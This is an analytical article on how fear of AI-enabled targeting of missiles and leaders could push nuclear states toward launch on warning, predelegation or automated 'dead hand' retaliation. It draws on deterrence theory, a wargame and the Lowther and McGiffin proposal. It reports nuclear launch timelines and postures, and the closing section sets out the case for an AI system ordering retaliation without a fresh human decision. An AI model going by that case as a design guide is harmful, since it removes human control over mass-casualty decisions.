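# Fear of AI-enabled first strikes and the pressure to automate nuclear retaliation

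## The security dilemma, second-strike forces and crisis stability

Automated retaliation is nuclear retaliation by a system that, once switched on, can order or carry out the strike without a further human decision. The idea dates from the Cold War, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it. A nuclear-armed state may come to fear that a rival can use AI to find its missiles and submarines, or to track and kill the leaders who could order their use. That fear gives it a reason to make its retaliation faster and less dependent on those leaders. Analysts disagree about how strong the reason is and whether a government would be right to act on it. They share a vocabulary, most of which strategists developed between 1950 and 1990 with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind.

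### The security dilemma

In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to protect itself from the others, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the competition continues. Herz saw the atomic stand-off of his time as an extreme case of this very old problem.

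In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) asked when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond and all may end up worse off, even if none of them wants a war. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but a British navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes could also raid other countries' coasts and cut their trade. The severity of the dilemma depends largely on how vulnerable states are. A state that could survive any surprise attack has time to let an ambiguous sign of menace pass, but a state that a single attack could destroy does not.

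Jervis then singled out two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's forces than to protect one's own. The second is whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state can arm for safety without looking like an aggressor, and a real aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys. Together the variables produce four situations, and Jervis gave a nuclear example of each.

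| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety buy the same weapons as aggressors, and gain by striking first. Example: both sides rely on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other's weapons. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and cautious states can find policies that suit both. Example: both sides rely on well-protected silo missiles with one warhead each, and think a limited nuclear war impossible. |
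| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch each other closely. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines, and submarine hunting works very well. | Doubly stable. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that nobody can find, and neither takes limited nuclear strikes seriously. |

Jervis thought it unlikely that anyone would learn to hunt missile submarines that well. AI that could reliably find them would create that situation. He also described how danger might arise between two states with no wish to attack. A government wants more protection than the other side's fear of retaliation gives it, so it works on submarine hunting. It is sure of its own peaceful intentions and assumes that the programme threatens nobody, but the other side sees its last safe weapons at risk.

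In this theory, leaders' beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves. Before 1914, European leaders thought that attacking gave a large advantage and planned accordingly, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. In the 1950s, leaders made the opposite mistake. Both superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles, and Jervis judged that the decade would have been more dangerous if their leaders had understood how much this vulnerability rewarded striking first. Fear of AI could therefore change what states do whether or not the AI works.

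### Why deterrence rests on the second strike

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear force or command that the opponent cannot retaliate effectively. It would be mostly counterforce, aimed at weapons and command systems rather than cities. It might include decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who can order retaliation. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation.

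Few strategists believe that a state can shield its cities from a large nuclear attack, so its safety depends on the attacker expecting a second strike. Both sides can have a second-strike capability at once, and when they do, Jervis argued, the effect is the same as if defence had the advantage. Either can cancel the other's spending on a first-strike force by spending much less on protecting its own weapons, and in a crisis neither has a reason to go first. The usual labels for offensive and defensive weapons are also reversed. A missile aimed at a city counts as defensive, because a state can credibly threaten to use it only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies. Defences for a state's own cities count as offensive, as do warheads accurate enough to destroy missiles in the ground.

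A silo is a hardened underground launcher whose fixed location an attacker can learn. Its missile can survive an attack if the silo withstands the blast, if there are too many silos for the attacker to destroy, or if the missile is launched before the warheads arrive. Suppose that two sides have 100 silo missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and that destroying a silo takes two warheads. An attacker that fires everything destroys 50 missiles and has none left to face the other 50. If each missile instead carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. For this reason, Jervis warned that missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads, or MIRVs, could recreate the doubly dangerous situation. Both calculations hold only if the victim's missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land.

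A mobile launcher, usually a large truck, survives by moving and hiding, so an attacker has to find it first. Missile submarines do the same under water. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, rates submarines the most survivable part of the US force but notes that they are hard to communicate with in combat. They stay submerged to remain hidden and listen for very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. Bombers survive by taking off. They need warning unless some are already in the air, but a government can send them up early and, unlike missiles, call them back.

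A state can retaliate with its submarines and missiles only if someone can give the order and the order can reach them. A state whose submarines nobody can find may therefore still fear decapitation, an attack on its leadership and its means of commanding its forces. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links that warn nuclear forces and carry orders to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that the US version consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

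### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it thinks war may be near. Arms-race stability is the peacetime condition in which neither side feels driven to answer the other's weapons with more of its own. Jervis separated the two by asking a different question about each. For arms races, he asked whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defensive spending to offset a dollar of offensive spending. For crises, he asked whether a state with its existing forces does better to strike or to absorb the other side's attack.

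States can race to build weapons without having a strong reason to strike first. Britain and Germany competed in building warships before the First World War, yet when war came each navy prepared to defend itself, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications ruled out a surprise attack on ships in harbour. On land, by contrast, both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, so the pressure to move was intense.

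At RAND, a US research institute, Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, gave a formal definition of a close relative, first-strike stability. It is the probability S(T) that no first strike takes place during a period T, which might be a century:

S(T) = 1 − ∫ P(x;T) F(x) dx

Here x is a state of the world, defined by how far a conflict has gone, what forces exist and what each side believes. P(x;T) dx is the chance that this state arises during the period, and F(x) is the chance that at least one side then strikes first. Nobody can supply the numbers, but the formula is useful because it separates two ways of lowering the risk, having fewer crises and making each one less likely to end in a strike. It also shows that even a small F(x) can produce a substantial overall risk if crises happen often enough.

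Davis thought analysts had paid too much attention to counting the missiles left after an exchange and too little to the decision-makers' state of mind. A leader who believes total war is certain and imminent will consider how much worse it would be to strike second than first, and may feel compelled to strike where a calm analyst would see no gain. Military doctrine can make this worse. Officers who must destroy the enemy's missiles promptly, and who doubt they could launch in time under attack, may conclude in a crisis that they have to strike first.

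Davis set aside cases in which computers control the weapons, but the formula also covers them. A system that retaliates against an attack that never happened has in effect struck first, so the rate of such errors belongs in F(x).

### From first warning to launch order

How long a leader has to respond depends on where the attack comes from. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says a missile from the other side of the world reaches the United States in about 30 minutes and one from a forward-deployed submarine in about 15. Hays gives shorter estimates of 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles.

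Several steps must be completed within that time, and the American procedure is the best publicly documented. In a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), infrared satellites detect a rising missile's hot plume about a minute after launch, and its engines burn for four to seven minutes. Ground radars detect the missile later. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor detect the threat, which guards against a fault in either.

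Officers then hold a series of conferences, the first to assess the data. If the warning still appears valid, the president joins, along with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, who explains the options. The others advise, but the president alone decides (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The president confirms his or her identity with a code card and picks an option, most likely one that planners prepared long before. The Pentagon sends the order as a short encrypted message, and crews check it and launch, with two people acting together.

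Launching missiles also takes time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, estimates two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes of an incoming missile's half-hour flight for warning and decision. A silo missile must also climb clear of the attack. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that it would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

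If a submarine-launched missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, those seven minutes and the minute before detection leave seven to confirm the attack, reach the president, explain the options and choose one. A 30-minute flight leaves 22 minutes, but assessment and communication use up much of that, and analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service expect the president to have fewer than ten.

Attack-time compression is the shrinking of the time between the first sign of an attack and the last moment leaders can respond. It troubles a state most when its weapons would not survive the attack. The Congressional Research Service (2021) noted that even in the Cold War a president could have delayed responding, because bombers could leave their bases and missiles on submarines might survive.

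### The range of retaliatory postures

Riding out an attack means waiting until warheads have landed before deciding to retaliate. It offers the best protection against false alarms, because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. But the state loses whatever the attacker hits, perhaps including its leaders, so the posture suits a state that trusts both its forces and its command to survive. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, describes a proposed compromise called "decide under attack," in which the president chooses retaliation while the missiles are in flight but orders the military to wait until a set later time to carry it out.

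Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. Normally, a leader still makes the decision. The policy protects silo missiles because an attacker who expects it must expect to hit empty silos. US officials recognized the option in the late 1950s, when planned early-warning radars were expected to give about 15 minutes' notice. Documents at the National Security Archive place it between pre-emption and riding out an attack, and it entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* uses "launch under attack" for firing before impact, whereas Hays reserves the term for a launch after the first detonations. The United States deliberately leaves unclear which of these it would do.

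The danger is that a state will retaliate against an attack that is not real. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why better warning does not remove this danger. A force that can react within fifteen minutes may deter very well, but whenever the alarm sounds its owner must either react at once and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing the force. Hardened silos, mobile missiles, submarines and airborne bombers ease this choice because they depend less on warning. Schelling, who also modelled how mutual fear can end in pre-emption, thought that such forces calm the opponent too, because it knows that the other side can wait.

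Launch on warning does little to help a state whose leaders may die before they can decide. Under predelegation, leaders authorize subordinates in advance to use weapons under stated conditions, such as the loss of contact with the capital. An attacker can then no longer prevent retaliation by killing a few people, but a commander might misjudge the situation or exceed the authority. Davis noted that such officers might have poorer information and advice than a president and might think mainly of completing their mission. According to Davis, US submarine crews in 1989 could launch without codes from the national leadership, though under stringent controls. Britain's prime minister similarly writes "letters of last resort" telling submarine captains what to do if they lose all communication. Hays found no public evidence of an American equivalent.

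A dead hand is a system that enables retaliation after an attack has killed the leadership or cut it off. It may be fully automatic or keep a human at the last step. With a human involved, the system might check for nuclear explosions and silence from command posts, then pass the power to launch to a crew in a protected bunker. The Soviet Perimeter system is the best-known example. Such a design protects against decapitation without giving many officers standing authority to launch. Because it can wait for explosions, it may also let leaders hold back when a warning is doubtful. Its weakness is that the crew may have little to go on except the machine's output. They would find it hard to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment.

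Full automation removes the crew, which protects retaliation against decapitation and against people who hesitate, refuse or run out of time. Schelling had worried that retaliation might fail because the leader was "too indecisive, or too wise, to act with the alacrity of an electronic computer." An automated system removes human judgment as well as indecision, so if its sensors or software are wrong, nobody can stop the launch. A system that waits for several detonations has far fewer ways to go wrong than one that fires on a radar track, but it leaves the silo missiles exposed to a first strike.

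### AI that hunts and AI that launches

AI has two possible uses in nuclear strategy that are easy to confuse. AI targeting, the use of AI to find, identify and track an opponent's forces or leaders and direct weapons at them, threatens the opponent's ability to launch a second strike. AI can also be used in a state's own launch decision, as part of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where the danger is error or loss of control. Neither use requires the other. A state that fears AI targeting can respond with more submarines or deeper bunkers, and a dead hand could run on a few fixed rules without AI.

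Saltini and colleagues distinguish between using AI in NC3 for warning, for decision support and for updating a state's own target lists. In the United States, they write, software already characterises threats from sensor data, tracks the readiness of forces, sets out options for commanders and, once a human has decided, composes the authenticated launch message.

Keeping a human in the loop means requiring a person to make the decision before a weapon is used. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use, in a statement that Hays reproduces. A president who had seven minutes to choose from a list of options sorted by software would meet this requirement, even if little of the judgment was the president's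 own.

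## The case that fear of AI targeting pushes states to automate retaliation

A state can use AI to find an opponent's weapons without using it to launch its own. The argument that AI targeting still leads to automated retaliation is that a government will doubt its weapons and leaders would survive an attack guided by a rival's AI. It will then want a way to retaliate that does not depend on their survival, and the quickest ways leave people out of the decision to launch. Horowitz (2026) gives a recent version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The logic dates to the late 1950s, when strategists writing for RAND explained how fear of an attack can help cause one.

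### From better surveillance to faster retaliation

A state might keep 100 nuclear missiles on trucks and move them around to hide them. Its planners believe that a rival could find and destroy 60 in a surprise attack, and that the other 40 are plenty to deter one. The rival then buys more satellites and drones, and software that searches their images as they arrive. In the system Horowitz describes, drones could watch the launchers continuously while algorithms combine several sources of intelligence fast enough to track them in near real time. At sea, sensors in narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect submarines as they pass through. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons might knock out command posts unusually quickly.

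Analysts disagree about whether AI could do all this against an opponent that is trying to hide. Those who take the threat seriously point out that no law of physics rules it out. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disarming strikes have been infeasible because they would cost too much at the scale required. Software that does the work of thousands of image analysts would lower part of that cost.

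The hunted state's planners now think the rival could destroy 95 missiles, leaving five, and missile defences might stop some of those. The state still has all its weapons, but its planners have lost confidence in a second strike.

Waiting then looks riskier. The government could wait out a doubtful radar track if 40 missiles were likely to survive an attack, but if only five were, it could lose nearly all its missiles by waiting.

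The government can try to restore the old number of surviving weapons with more launchers, decoys or submarines, but these take years to build. It can change its procedures much sooner, for instance by planning to launch on warning. If it doubts that its leaders would be alive and reachable in time, it can authorize subordinates in advance to launch, or install a system that launches without an order from the leaders. The pressure to automate therefore depends on the fear of decapitation, because a state that worried only about its missiles could stop at launch on warning.

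Finally, the rival's analysts see an opponent that would fire sooner, on less evidence and perhaps without a human decision. They cannot be sure that it would fire only in retaliation, and a mistaken launch would kill as many people as a deliberate one. The rival therefore has a new reason to want to destroy the opponent's missiles before launch, and it improves its surveillance again.

A state that believes its weapons are easier to find will almost inevitably feel less safe. It is much less certain that the state will choose automation over the other remedies, and Horowitz himself lists reasons why militaries might hold back. The rival could also react in the opposite way and give up trying to disarm its opponent if it becomes convinced that retaliation is certain.

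### Why belief is enough

Horowitz remarks in a footnote that states' behavior here depends mainly on perception rather than reality. Nearly all the evidence that would correct a mistaken perception is secret. A state cannot prove that it has learned to find its opponent's launchers without showing the opponent which ones to move, and if it has not learned to find them, it gains from letting the opponent worry. The opponent cannot test this capability itself, because only the other state knows what its software detects in the images.

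Cold War governments could count each other's missiles from orbit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI this way, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore look at the same programme and reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Planners are also likely to overrate a rival, because that mistake wastes money, while underrating it could lose the country. Rendall and colleagues conclude that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to strike in a crisis.

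The problem may be worse while the technology is new. Horowitz divides the life of a new technology into three stages. People first expect more of it than it can do, then trust it less than it deserves, and finally learn what it is good for. He places the greatest danger to nuclear stability in the first stage, when a military might trust a warning algorithm too much, or take chances in a crisis because it believes AI lets it see everything. A state that fears being targeted would be prone to the same error, and could overrate both its rival's surveillance and the automated system it adopted in response.

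### Why warning looks like targeting

A state could in principle calm its opponent by building AI surveillance only for early warning, but it would have great difficulty proving that it had done so. Reuters' *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* (2018) described classified American research on using AI to anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and to track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The software would search satellite images and other data for signs that a crew was preparing to fire. One official told Reuters that the United States should do everything it could to "find that missile before they launch it." Early notice would allow time for diplomacy or, if an attack were imminent, more time to destroy the missiles on the ground or intercept them.

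A system that warns of a launch needs the same information as an officer choosing targets. It has to locate launchers, recognize them under camouflage, and detect when one leaves its shelter or raises its missile. Warning and targeting systems differ in how many launchers they can follow at once, how long they can follow each one, and how quickly they pass a location to a weapon. These capabilities all depend on software and communications links that the other side cannot inspect. In Jervis's terms, AI surveillance is therefore a force whose offensive and defensive versions look alike.

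A state whose missile launchers are being tracked might not feel safer even if it believed the tracking was defensive. In a crisis, it would move its launchers out of their garrisons to protect them, and in satellite images that looks much like the start of an attack. A rival that had promised to destroy missiles only when a launch was imminent might sincerely conclude that a launch was about to happen.

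### Schelling and the reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this kind of mutual suspicion could lead two rational players to turn a small initial danger into a large one, through what he called a "multiplier" effect. The analysis became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each therefore has a reason to fire first in self-defence.

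In Schelling's first model, each of two sides chooses whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets 1, and if both attack, each gets 0. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Peace is the best outcome for both, so they have no quarrel that justifies war. Schelling then adds a basic risk that a side will attack even though it should not, because of irrationality, an accident or a misjudgement of what it wants. Both sides know the size of this risk.

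Suppose the basic risk is 20% for each side. A side that decides to attack gets 0.5 in the 80% of cases in which the other holds fire, and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.4. If both decide to hold fire, each averages 0.64, so they hold fire and the risk on each side stays at 20%. If the basic risk is 80%, attacking is worth 0.1 and holding fire only 0.04, so both attack at once. Attacking becomes the better choice when the basic risk rises above 50%.

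Mutual suspicion does not build up gradually between these outcomes. If the basic risk that the other side will attack is not enough to make either side attack, both can work this out, and their fears about each other's fears add nothing to that risk.

The tipping point does move, however. When Schelling varied a side's chance of achieving surprise, he found that the higher it was, the smaller the basic risk needed to set off an attack. He concluded that a side can gain by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. A state that invests in AI targeting increases its capacity for surprise, which brings both sides closer to the point at which they attack, even if the state wants only protection.

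Schelling also found two ways in which fear does compound. The first is through nervousness. If fear makes the householder more likely to shoot, and the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened too, each makes the other more dangerous. This reaction is more physiological than strategic, since neither is choosing the best course of action.

The other way involves warning systems, and it works even if both governments are perfectly rational. A warning system can miss an attacking bomber or mistake a seagull for one. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, its owner can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will accept more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. Each false alarm may set off that government's forces, so its opponent is now in greater danger and makes its own warning system more sensitive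 too. That gives the first government a reason to adjust again.

Whether the process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side adds half a percentage point to its risk of a mistaken attack for every point the other adds. If one side begins by adding a full point, the process stops when it has added about 1.33 points and its opponent about 0.67. If each matches the other point for point, the process never stops. Schelling noted that a government might instead become more careful if its opponent's warning system had also become better at detecting attacks, because a mistaken attack on that opponent would then have worse consequences.

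This model comes close to describing automated retaliation. The government decides how little evidence its system needs before attacking, and therefore how often it will attack by mistake, but never decides on the attack itself. Once the process settles, both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems, but an agreement to use them would be hard to enforce. Much depends on how long each side will wait to be sure and what risks it will accept in an emergency. Inspectors cannot see these by examining the equipment, and they would have as much trouble checking a line of code that sets a launch threshold.

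Later economists found that fear can also compound when states are unsure of each other's motives. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two states deciding whether to buy new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither buys, but will buy if it expects the other to. There is a small chance that a state will buy regardless, and neither knows which kind of opponent it faces.

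If 1% of states always arm, for example, then a rather anxious state, one that arms whenever it sees a 1% risk that its opponent will, must arm too. States must now allow for both kinds of opponent, so the risk they see might rise to 3%, which is enough to make slightly calmer states arm. The reasoning continues until every state arms. Baliga and Sjöström found that, without communication, an arms race was the only equilibrium, however small the initial chance. They also found that if that chance is small enough, talk alone between the two states can bring the risk of a race close to zero.

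*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) found that adding weapons always deters when each side knows exactly how the other sees the situation, but can make peace either easier or harder to sustain when each is unsure what the other will do.

Schelling's all-or-nothing result therefore holds only if both governments know how likely the other is to attack without good reason. They cannot know this when surveillance programmes are secret and the reliability of launch systems is unknown. Their situation is then closer to the models in which fear multiplies, although we cannot determine the size of the effect from these models.

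### Ellsberg's strike-or-wait comparison

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, approached the problem from the side of a single decision-maker. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared what a government can expect if it strikes now with what it can expect if it waits. In simplified form, let P be the value of peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first, and let q be the government's estimate of the chance that the other side will attack. Striking gives F. Waiting gives peace with probability 1 − q and a surprise attack with probability q, or (1 − q)P + qS on average. The government does better to strike when

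q > (P − F)/(P − S)

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk." The higher it is, the more certain a government has to be that an attack is coming before a first strike makes sense. In the numbers below, peace is 0 and being struck first is −100.

| Situation | Value of striking first (F) | Strike only if the chance of being attacked exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent can probably retaliate | −80 | 0.8 |
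| AI targeting destroys most of the opponent's weapons | −40 | 0.4 |
| Retaliation is certain and complete | −100 | 1.0 |

In the first row, a government prefers to strike only if it is more than 80% sure of an attack, so a single ambiguous warning should not persuade it. In the second row, it has acquired AI targeting and expects much weaker retaliation, so it prefers to strike even if it thinks an attack is somewhat less likely than not. Ellsberg warned that when one side's retaliatory force is very vulnerable, the other might rationally strike on highly ambiguous evidence, of the kind any warning system occasionally produces.

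The hunted state's threshold also falls, because it now has more to lose by being struck first. If S drops from −100 to −160 while F stays at −80, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Ellsberg illustrated both effects with an American plan of his time to put exposed, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The missiles would have added little to the damage the Soviet Union could expect after a well-planned first strike of its own, but they would have made an American first strike more effective, and so made waiting more dangerous for Moscow. The Soviet Union would then have needed less evidence of an American attack to prefer striking first, and would have had more reason to expect one. Ellsberg suggested that Schelling's reciprocal fear matters most when the critical risk is low on both sides, and AI targeting could create that condition.

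In the last row of the table, retaliation is certain. A first strike is then as bad as being struck first, so the threshold rises to 1.0 and no warning, however alarming, makes attacking worthwhile. Ellsberg thought the United States could get close to this with weapons such as missile submarines, which would be hard to destroy and would add little to its ability to strike first.

An automated system that retaliates after a state's leaders are killed could deter a first strike, so automation can stabilize a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems may have been more credible because humans had less control over them.

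The same system also raises q, because an opponent has to add the chance that the machine will launch by mistake to the chance that its owner will attack on purpose. This does not make a first strike attractive as long as the opponent is sure that it cannot escape retaliation, since the threshold is then 1.0. The system becomes dangerous when the opponent thinks it can find and disable it. F then stays well above −100 while q rises, and both favour striking first. A government that automates because it fears AI targeting may well be in this position, since a rival that can find its missiles might also find the bunkers and transmitters that the system relies on.

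### When automation pays

Ellsberg's comparison concerns the decision to attack, which differs from a government's peacetime choice of a retaliatory posture. Automating retaliation may make a deliberate attack on the country less likely, but it adds a risk that the country's own forces will launch by mistake. The following example is the author's illustration, and its figures are not estimates for any real country.

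Suppose that a government would lose as much from a false launch, since its opponent would retaliate, as from a surprise attack. Automation is then worthwhile if it cuts the yearly risk of attack by more than it adds in yearly risk of false launch. An insecure state that believes automation would cut its risk of attack from 1% a year to 0.2% should accept any system whose risk of false launch is below 0.8% a year. At that limit, the chance of at least one false launch over ten years is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 7.7%. For a secure state that believes it could cut its risk of attack from 0.10% a year to 0.09%, the limit is 0.01% a year, or about 0.1% over ten years.

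Both governments use the same rule and are equally averse to nuclear war. The insecure one tolerates 80 times as much risk of starting a war by accident, only because it is more afraid. If AI targeting makes secure states insecure, this rule leads them to accept systems they would once have rejected as reckless.

The rule also leaves out harm to other countries. A false launch would devastate the country it hit, and perhaps its neighbours, before any retaliation reached the state that fired. Suppose two insecure states face each other, and each can buy a system with a 0.7% yearly risk of false launch. The table gives one state's approximate yearly risk of destruction from all causes.

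| | Rival does not automate | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State does not automate** | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| **State automates** | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Whatever the rival does, the state lowers its own risk by a tenth of a percentage point if it automates. The rival reasons the same way, so both automate, and each ends up with a yearly risk of 1.6% instead of 1.0%, or about 15% instead of 9.6% over ten years. The risk rises because each state's automation endangers its rival much more than it protects itself. Schelling noticed the same problem with warning systems. A state that guards against false alarms also benefits other states, which contribute nothing, while a state that guards against surprise harms them. Governments therefore do too little to guard against false alarms and too much to guard against surprise.

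The example is sensitive to its assumptions. If a false launch would be twice as bad for the state as an attack, the acceptable risk falls by half. If the rival never learns that the system exists, the system does nothing to deter an attack. The figures are also very hard to know. A false-launch risk of 0.8% a year means an average of one false launch in about 125 years, so a government could run such a system for decades without learning whether the true rate was half or double that. An anxious government would have to choose based on its engineers' assurances and its own fear of attack.

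### Horowitz on confidence in the second strike

Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, centres his argument on insecure states' greater tolerance for risk. He argues that the less confident nuclear-armed states are that they could retaliate, the more likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways that increase the chance of escalation at machine speed.

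This would explain some differences between countries. Senior American officials, who trust their second-strike forces, have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI in the core of the nuclear system. Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional arms, has shown interest in nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and bombers. Horowitz expects that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than states that feel secure. Rendall and colleagues also think automated nuclear decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

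The argument that AI surveillance leads to automated retaliation combines several parts of Horowitz's article, which does not make the connection directly. When he discusses sensors that track launchers and submarines, he warns that the state being tracked could feel pressure to strike first, before it loses its weapons. He discusses automation when he considers how insecure states weigh a system's speed and endurance against its unreliability. He returns to it when he discusses agreements on human control, which he thinks such states may be less willing to sign if they fear decapitation at machine speed. A frightened state might also prepare to strike early but leave the decision with its leaders.

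Horowitz describes a separate pressure to automate that doesn't depend on a threat to hidden missiles. Militaries want AI in conventional war because it lets them act faster than their opponents. A government may fear losing such a war, or its leaders, before it has time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That gives it a reason to adopt launch on warning or predelegation in advance. Hypersonic missiles and other fast weapons could have a similar effect, but Horowitz thinks AI adds to the problem because people under time pressure may also trust an algorithm too much and defer to its judgement. If he is right, proof that submarines and mobile launchers are still safe from AI would remove only one of the pressures to automate.

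Some governments may automate retaliation for reasons that have little to do with foreign attack. Horowitz suggests that autocrats, who often distrust their own soldiers, could see algorithms as a way to ensure that nobody disobeys a launch order. If an autocracy automated after a rival improved its surveillance, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was responding to the rival or would have automated anyway.

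Militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems, and Horowitz writes that it is hard to make a strong empirical claim, "or even a weak one," about its effect on stability. He presents the link between confidence and risk-taking as a prediction that will be tested in the coming years.

### A wargame on vulnerable command systems

The closest thing to an experimental test comes from research on cyberattacks. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In a second, more intense scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

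Some teams learned that the neighbour could probably disable their nuclear command system with a cyberattack, and that nobody knew how to fix the weakness. Some learned that they could do the same to the neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned each team the weakness, the ability to attack, both or neither. A team with the weakness is in a similar position to a state that fears decapitation, because the attack would leave it still armed but unable to order the use of its weapons.

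None of the teams that were only vulnerable used nuclear weapons in either scenario, and many of their players said that vulnerability had made them more restrained. But many vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by predelegating launch authority or automating it. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell the neighbour about this plan. Another wanted to emphasize "dead hand orders" as a warning that pre-emption would be fatal for the attacker too. These players turned to automation for the reason given in the argument, and they expected it to deter attacks.

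Teams that could attack the neighbour's command system behaved more aggressively. In the second scenario, 21% of teams with this ability and no weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of teams with both the ability and a weakness. No team without the ability did so. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which also led teams towards attacking the neighbour's nuclear forces. If AI targeting has the same effect, the targeted state's fear would be partly justified even if the technology works less well than its owner thinks.

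The game is better evidence that a vulnerable command system pushes states to automate than it is for the rest of the argument. The players faced a cyberattack rather than a search for their missiles, and the researchers deliberately made the threat more severe than a real one would probably be. Only 16% of the players described themselves as nuclear experts, and none had to face the consequences of the system they chose. The teams also had no live opponent, so the game could not show whether a neighbour that learned of a dead hand would back down or look harder for a way to disable it.

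## The case for building an automated retaliation system

Some strategists think a government with these fears would be right to automate retaliation. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States let an AI-based system detect a nuclear attack, choose a response from options the president had already approved, and order it. Both men had worked for years on American nuclear policy and forces. They wrote mainly about missiles that arrive too fast or too quietly for the president to respond, and they listed weaponized AI among the threats but said little about it. Their reasoning also applies to AI targeting, because a rival that can track the president gains most if its missiles arrive before the president can act.

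### Too little time to decide

The president's time to respond shrank from hours to minutes when missiles replaced bombers. Lowther and McGiffin argued that newer weapons could leave almost none. A hypersonic cruise missile flies under power at about five times the speed of sound, and a RAND engineer said it could hit its target six minutes after launch. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from a ballistic missile and steers around defences, and its target can remain unclear until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but they fly low and take roundabout routes, so radar may miss them. A Russian firm sells a launcher for them that looks like a shipping container. Such missiles might strike first and knock out parts of the command system, leaving the president to face the main attack with poor communications and conflicting reports.

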